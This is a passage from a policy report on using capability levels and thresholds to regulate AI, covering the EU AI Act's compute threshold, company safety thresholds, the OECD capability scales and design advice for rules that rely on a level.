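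The threshold's weakness is that it uses computing power as a stand-in for capability, and the link between the two keeps changing. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued for three more years, a developer in 2026 could use about 4 × 10²³ operations, far below the threshold, to match a 2023 model that took 10²⁵.

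Performance also depends on how much computing a model uses after training. The o3 preview scored higher when it used more computing to answer the same puzzles, but both results would fall on the same side of a threshold based on training compute.

The threshold can cover too many models as well as too few. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, which shows that governments can also have an interest in where it is set. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and other experts supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. Rebuttals would help developers of harmless large models but wouldn't bring dangerous small models under the rule.

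The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. Its research arm has studied alternatives, including safety benchmarks and how widely people use a model, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, it still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) called this an early test of whether the Act can keep up.

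### Company thresholds for particular dangers

AI companies' own safety policies attach duties to specific abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computers. This makes it much clearer how to respond to a rating. If a model might help someone make a pathogen, its developer can filter biology requests, whereas a rating of "Competent AGI" wouldn't indicate which requests to filter.

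Specific thresholds also make it easier to act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did with its biological safeguards for GPT-5. Acting early is sensible if a missed danger does far more harm than an unnecessary filter. It would be a poor way to decide whether Microsoft should lose its exclusive rights, because a false alarm would take money from one company to benefit another.

The main objection is that the companies grade themselves. Aguilera Briones compares the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic with the audit questions. At OpenAI, company leaders make the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the policy. Anthropic also certifies its own models, but it publishes risk reports and a log of policy changes, and aims to add independent outside review. The Microsoft agreement of October 2025 went further by giving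 outside experts a formal role, but none of these arrangements gives one to the affected public.

A company can also remove a threshold it no longer wants, as OpenAI did with its Low and Medium autonomy ratings.

### What the OECD scales say of current systems

The AI Capability Indicators from the OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, divide human abilities into nine domains, each with its own five-level scale. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system must reliably show most of the abilities described for that level. The OECD doesn't combine the nine ratings into an overall rating.

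| Domain | Level in November 2024 | Main obstacle to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception, and no body or identity in language models |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | Little intention or judgement of its own work |
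| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Poor at handling unfamiliar information and judging its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No steady learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Trouble with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Needs controlled surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Unreliable at tasks with several steps |

These ratings describe the best AI in each domain, so the column as a whole doesn't describe ChatGPT or any other single system. The OECD gives AlphaZero, a game-playing program, as an example of level 3 creativity, but considers language models typical of level 2. In problem solving, the level 2 rating describes specialized planning programs. Language models can handle problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the OECD puts them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve.

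The ratings also depend on how the experts built the scales. They put abilities that AI already had at the lower levels and the remaining ones at the top, so every current rating was 2 or 3. Levels in different domains don't measure the same distance from human ability. A higher level also doesn't always include the lower ones. On the knowledge scale, financial accounting is a typical level 1 task and writing stories is a level 3 task, but a language model that writes a good story may still invent a figure in the accounts.

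The ratings also do not describe today's systems. The OECD left reasoning models such as o3 for the next edition, but its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page listed no new edition by June 2026. Some judgements are clearly out of date. For example, the OECD wrote that language models seemed unable to produce work that advances human thought, but an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

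New policy work can rely on old ratings. Hobbs and colleagues start their scenarios from the late 2024 ratings. In the scenario where progress stalls, the nine levels stay the same until 2030, and AI systems complete software tasks of up to about four hours at least half the time. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reportedly reached 12 hours. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) also uses the scales, to compare AI's abilities with what different occupations require. It finds AI closest to routine information and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility. If it relies on the 2024 ratings, it probably underestimates how close AI has come to some occupations.

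### Are general levels still worth having?

Compute thresholds and lists of dangers can both miss general progress. A model might become good enough to replace many office workers without crossing a threshold for biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement. It might also be dangerous in a way nobody listed. Since scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, a large jump in general ability is a reasonable warning that specific dangers may have grown too.

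That is a better argument for using a general level to trigger more testing than for using it to trigger a ban or a fine, because the level doesn't identify the danger. If the tests find nothing, the developer has lost some time and money, whereas a mistaken ban could remove a useful product from the market.

Levels also give officials a common language. An education minister can understand that AI can write essays but can't steadily learn from experience, and can discuss this with a labour minister who has never seen a benchmark. The OECD designed its scales for readers outside the field, and they work well for this purpose when someone keeps them up to date. But Aguilera Briones distinguishes between definitions that help people coordinate and definitions that settle disputes. Two ministers can have a useful conversation about "human-level" AI while meaning slightly different things by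 it, but a court deciding whether a company owes €15 million needs a single meaning.

### What to write into a rule that uses a level

Some rules may still need a level, for example to decide when an AI system may do a job without supervision. The rule should fix the eight parts of the placement in advance, including the exact system, tasks and pass mark. It should also settle several matters that a forecaster can leave open:

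- **Version:** The rule should name a dated version of the scheme. Later revisions should count only after the rule-maker adopts them, and not for results already in.
- **Testers:** People with no stake in the result should run the test, and the rule should say who chooses them, who pays them and who hears appeals.
- **Doubtful results:** A system that succeeds 88% of the time will pass a test that requires 90 successes in 100 attempts about one time in three. The rule should require a retest or a safety margin near the line, and say whether the duty or right applies in the meantime.
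- **Expiry:** The placement should lapse after a fixed period, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its memory.
- **Consequence:** The rule should say exactly what the level triggers and why that level is relevant to it.

Suppose a tax authority wants to let AI systems file returns without human review once they reach a "Competent" level. It could require a named version of a system, using the same tools customers get, to prepare at least 95 of 100 unpublished test returns as accurately as the median licensed tax preparer. Two independent laboratories would run the test, and approval would last one tax year. The rule would then no longer need the word "Competent", because developers would know from these requirements what their systems had to do.
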